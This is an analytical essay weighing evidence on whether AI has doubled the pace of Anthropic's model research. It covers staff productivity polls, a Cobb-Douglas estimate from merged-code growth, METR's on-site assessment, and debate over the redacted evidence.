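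Outsiders have therefore depended on the companies, which have supplied most details about the technology and its risks, as Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

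Anthropic's safety policy also attaches consequences to how much AI speeds up research, through a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's help with research is a plausible cause. Much of the argument has therefore been about whether the speedup is above or below a factor of two.

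### What the staff said

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and risks. For the Claude Opus 4.6 card, in February 2026, it asked 16 members of staff how much the model raised their productivity. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. In other words, the most cautious person felt 1.3 times as productive, the most enthusiastic 8 times, and the average was about 2.5 times. In so small a group, one answer can move the mean a long way. If only one person said 700%, the other 15 averaged

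*(16 × 152% − 700%) / 15 ≈ 115%*

Anthropic also cited a staff survey in its February 2026 Risk Report as evidence that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

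One answer matters here because even 16 real noes would be weak evidence. If a tenth of a company's researchers would say yes to a question, there is a 19% chance (0.9^16) that a random sample of 16 would contain no yes. Someone who skips the question may also be less sure than those who say no.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May 2026, adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and the survey.

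The median estimate of AI's productivity boost in Anthropic's staff survey had reached 4x by March 2026, around the time of Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research responded with a post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. Redwood asked what the survey question was and how long staff spent answering it. If Anthropic considered the poll low-effort, Redwood argued, the company should say so or leave such polls out. Redwood also asked for the considered views of named senior people, even if they could not share all their reasons.

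Reported gains depend heavily on whether the wording refers to speed or value. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median reported gain was 3 times for speed but at most 2 times for value. A fourfold gain in speed could therefore be a twofold gain in value.

### Borrowing an error from 2025

A system card reported staff estimates of a median gain of 2 times and a mean above 3 times among heavy users. Some readers rejected these estimates because of METR's 2025 trial. A LessWrong commenter, wunan, wrote, "I basically just don't believe it," citing METR's finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

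The trial justifies only a limited discount. Dividing by the developers' average error, a factor of about 1.49, reduces a claimed gain of 2 times to 1.3, and 4 times to 2.7, so AI would still be helping Anthropic's staff considerably even if they were as wrong as the developers. To conclude that it wasn't helping at all, a reader would also have to assume that it slowed the staff down as it did the developers. But that slowdown came from early-2025 tools, and METR's later experiment pointed to a speedup.

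Thomas Kwa of METR suggests that the misjudgement came partly from inexperience with AI, a problem that Anthropic's staff don't have. This is a weak defence of the polls, because experience did not clearly help the developers in the trial, and people who use AI for nearly everything rarely find out how long their work would take without it. Nobody has checked how accurate people are when they report fourfold gains, so the staff may be wrong by more than the developers were. The old result is a good reason to distrust the size of the staff's estimates, though it gives little reason to assume that the true gain is zero.

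### Counting code instead of asking people

In July 2026, Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic had reported between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Code is only part of research, so Kwa used a standard economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, to combine it with everything else researchers do, such as thinking, writing and running experiments:

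*research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)*

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it to one half and assumed that AI did nothing for the other work, which gives

*8^0.5 ≈ 2.8*

If the assumptions hold, then, coding agents made Anthropic's researchers 2.8 times as productive.

The Cobb-Douglas function also fixes the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily extra code can replace other work. Kwa tried other values, allowing researchers to divide their time optimally, and the result hardly changed.

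| Elasticity | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 (code is a good substitute) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If code is a poor substitute for researchers' other work, they soon have enough of it and spend their time on other things. Only an enormous coding speedup could then explain eight times as much code, but the time it frees still raises their overall output. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all day coding, and a smaller speedup explains the same increase.

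Kwa rejects much lower elasticities because they imply absurd speedups. At 0.25, the value Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI output and human effort in software, coding would have to be about 270 times as fast. But Kwa assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. If much of the new code is padding, coding could have sped up far less, and a severe bottleneck is plausible again.

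The calculation also depends partly on opinion. Kwa set *β* to one half because that was roughly the median answer when people were asked. The gain would be 1.9 times if 30% of time were spent on coding, and 4.3 times if 70% were.

Research also needs computing power, which coding agents don't supply. To allow for this, Kwa borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*pace of R&D = researcher output^0.55 × computing power^0.45*

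With computing power unchanged, 2.83 times the researcher output gives 1.77 times the pace, and doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the output. Kwa therefore sees no contradiction with the Mythos Preview system card of April 2026, in which Anthropic put the acceleration "well short of" a doubling. In the first quarter, staff merged 5.8 times as much code as before, which by the same calculation gives 1.6 times the pace.

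### How much of the code was worth writing?

Kwa lists several reasons why the eightfold result could be too high. One is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added roughly 1.8 times as many lines with it (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing 8 by 1.8 gives about 4.4 times as much code.

Researchers may also be writing code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the connections between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics to run one check. An agent might do such work more than 20 times as fast as a person, but the result may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Researchers may even write code because coding with AI is fun. The formulas assume that they divide their time to get the most research done, but people in the 2025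 trial used AI freely even though it slowed them down.

Nate Rush thinks these discounts could be enough to sink the argument. He agrees that a doubling of researcher output is plausible but objects to drawing so much from one measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, he suggests, Anthropic might be producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. The same two formulas then give a much smaller effect:

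| Increase in useful code | Researcher output | Pace of R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times (every line counts) | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.4 times (discount for wordiness) | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 2.5 times (Rush's suggestion) | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Kwa reasonably replies that a switch from human style to wordier AI style can't explain much of the rise in code per person from 2.5 to 8 times the old level, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when the figure was 2.5. But Kwa concedes that people who no longer have time to read the code might let it become more bloated. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5 times for researchers, before counting any help with work other than coding, which would raise it.

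A commenter on Kwa's post describes another way a team can produce more code without a matching gain in results. The commenter's team now tests more product ideas, more cheaply, but finds good ones about as often as before. This example comes from product development, not AI research, but Anthropic could check its own records for a similar pattern, which outsiders cannot do.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

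METR got a much closer look at Anthropic in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the data covered unreleased models, but that METR neither asked for nor received access to try them.

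Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

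A before-and-after comparison also has no control group. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

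To credit AI with the acceleration, METR had to rule out other causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR thought that other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

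The result surprised some well-informed sceptics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one either. Mowshowitz argues that they should have been less surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that the speedup was large. The insiders seem to have been right, but METR's estimate isn't fully independent confirmation, since it comes mostly from the company's own data.

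### How 12 and 2 can both be right

In October, Anthropic staff also voted by emoji in informal Slack polls. According to Brinsa, they estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them roughly 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

A company whose staff work 12 times as fast will not necessarily improve its models 12 times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains that a company's models improve partly because it trains them with more computing power and partly because its researchers find better methods. AI mainly speeds up the search for methods, but that search also needs computing power for experiments, so researchers may code an idea in an afternoon and still wait days for a test run.

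Suppose that labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods. In the simplest version of Cotra's model, 12 times the labour then improves methods √12, or about 3.5, times as fast. Suppose too that methods and training compute each supplied half of the earlier progress, and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. The overall pace is then

*½ × 3.5 + ½ × 1 ≈ 2.2*

That is close to METR's estimate. Cotra works in the other direction, estimating that a doubled pace would require a gain in labour of 4 to 9 times. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, which she considers very uncertain, and notes that it matches the staff's figure of 12 well.

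The match supports the poll less than it seems to. By the calculation above, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is compatible with a 4- to 21-fold gain in labour. The benchmark scores would still fit if staff were overestimating their speed by a factor of three.

The two figures may also describe different things. Cotra's 10 means that people do everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. Someone voting in a Slack poll is more likely to think of the tasks they now give to AI, including some they would never have done by hand. They can be right about the speed gain on those tasks and still produce far less than 12 times the value, as with the interactive chart that took one hour instead of thirty.

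In the interviews, one researcher told METR that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never got done, and that with AI the staff now test many more. The researcher was in a position to see this change in how the staff work. Testing more ideas is one way AI could improve the models, but it is also a reason to expect speed gains to exceed value gains, since people had presumably skipped the less promising experiments first.

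Another interviewee named hiring as probably the biggest factor in the speedup. Nobody could have inferred this explanation from the benchmark scores, because more staff and better tools would both raise them. This causal judgement could be wrong, but METR had headcount data to compare it with. Staff also described early signs of AI working more independently on some parts of model training, which a poll about personal speed would miss.

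### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

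Anthropic's reason is plausible. If the hidden evidence shows how to speed up research, publishing it could make the problem worse. But the same redactions would suit a company protecting its commercial lead, and readers can't tell which motive led to them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

There is still some reason to give METR's conclusion more weight than a company's own statement. METR reported an unwelcome slowdown in 2025, and if Mowshowitz is right about what its team expected, the doubling went against their expectations too. But METR depends on companies for access, and a good record on published data is only indirect evidence of how well it judges hidden data.

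Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows what outside access can reveal. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version, where it said that this estimate was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

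Forum readers had mostly worried that Anthropic's staff were exaggerating. But in the August report, the public wording made the acceleration look smaller than the private evidence suggested. The missing answer in February probably had the same effect, since a "no" presumably helped the case that the risk was low. A company in Anthropic's position has reasons to overstate its progress, because fast progress attracts investors, and reasons to understate it, because crossing a safety threshold brings obligations and scrutiny. Readers therefore can't tell from motive alone whether to adjust its figures up or down. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra interpreted METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it.

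In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written before METR published its assessment, Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, and that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that others could clearly verify or refute. Companies could publish some of the missing information without helping a competitor. Anthropic could release the exact wording of its polls, the number of respondents and the spread of their answers. It could also give a second evaluator the same data as METR. Anthropic already works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and if another group estimated the speedup before seeing METR's figure, readers would learn how much the estimate depended on the evaluator.
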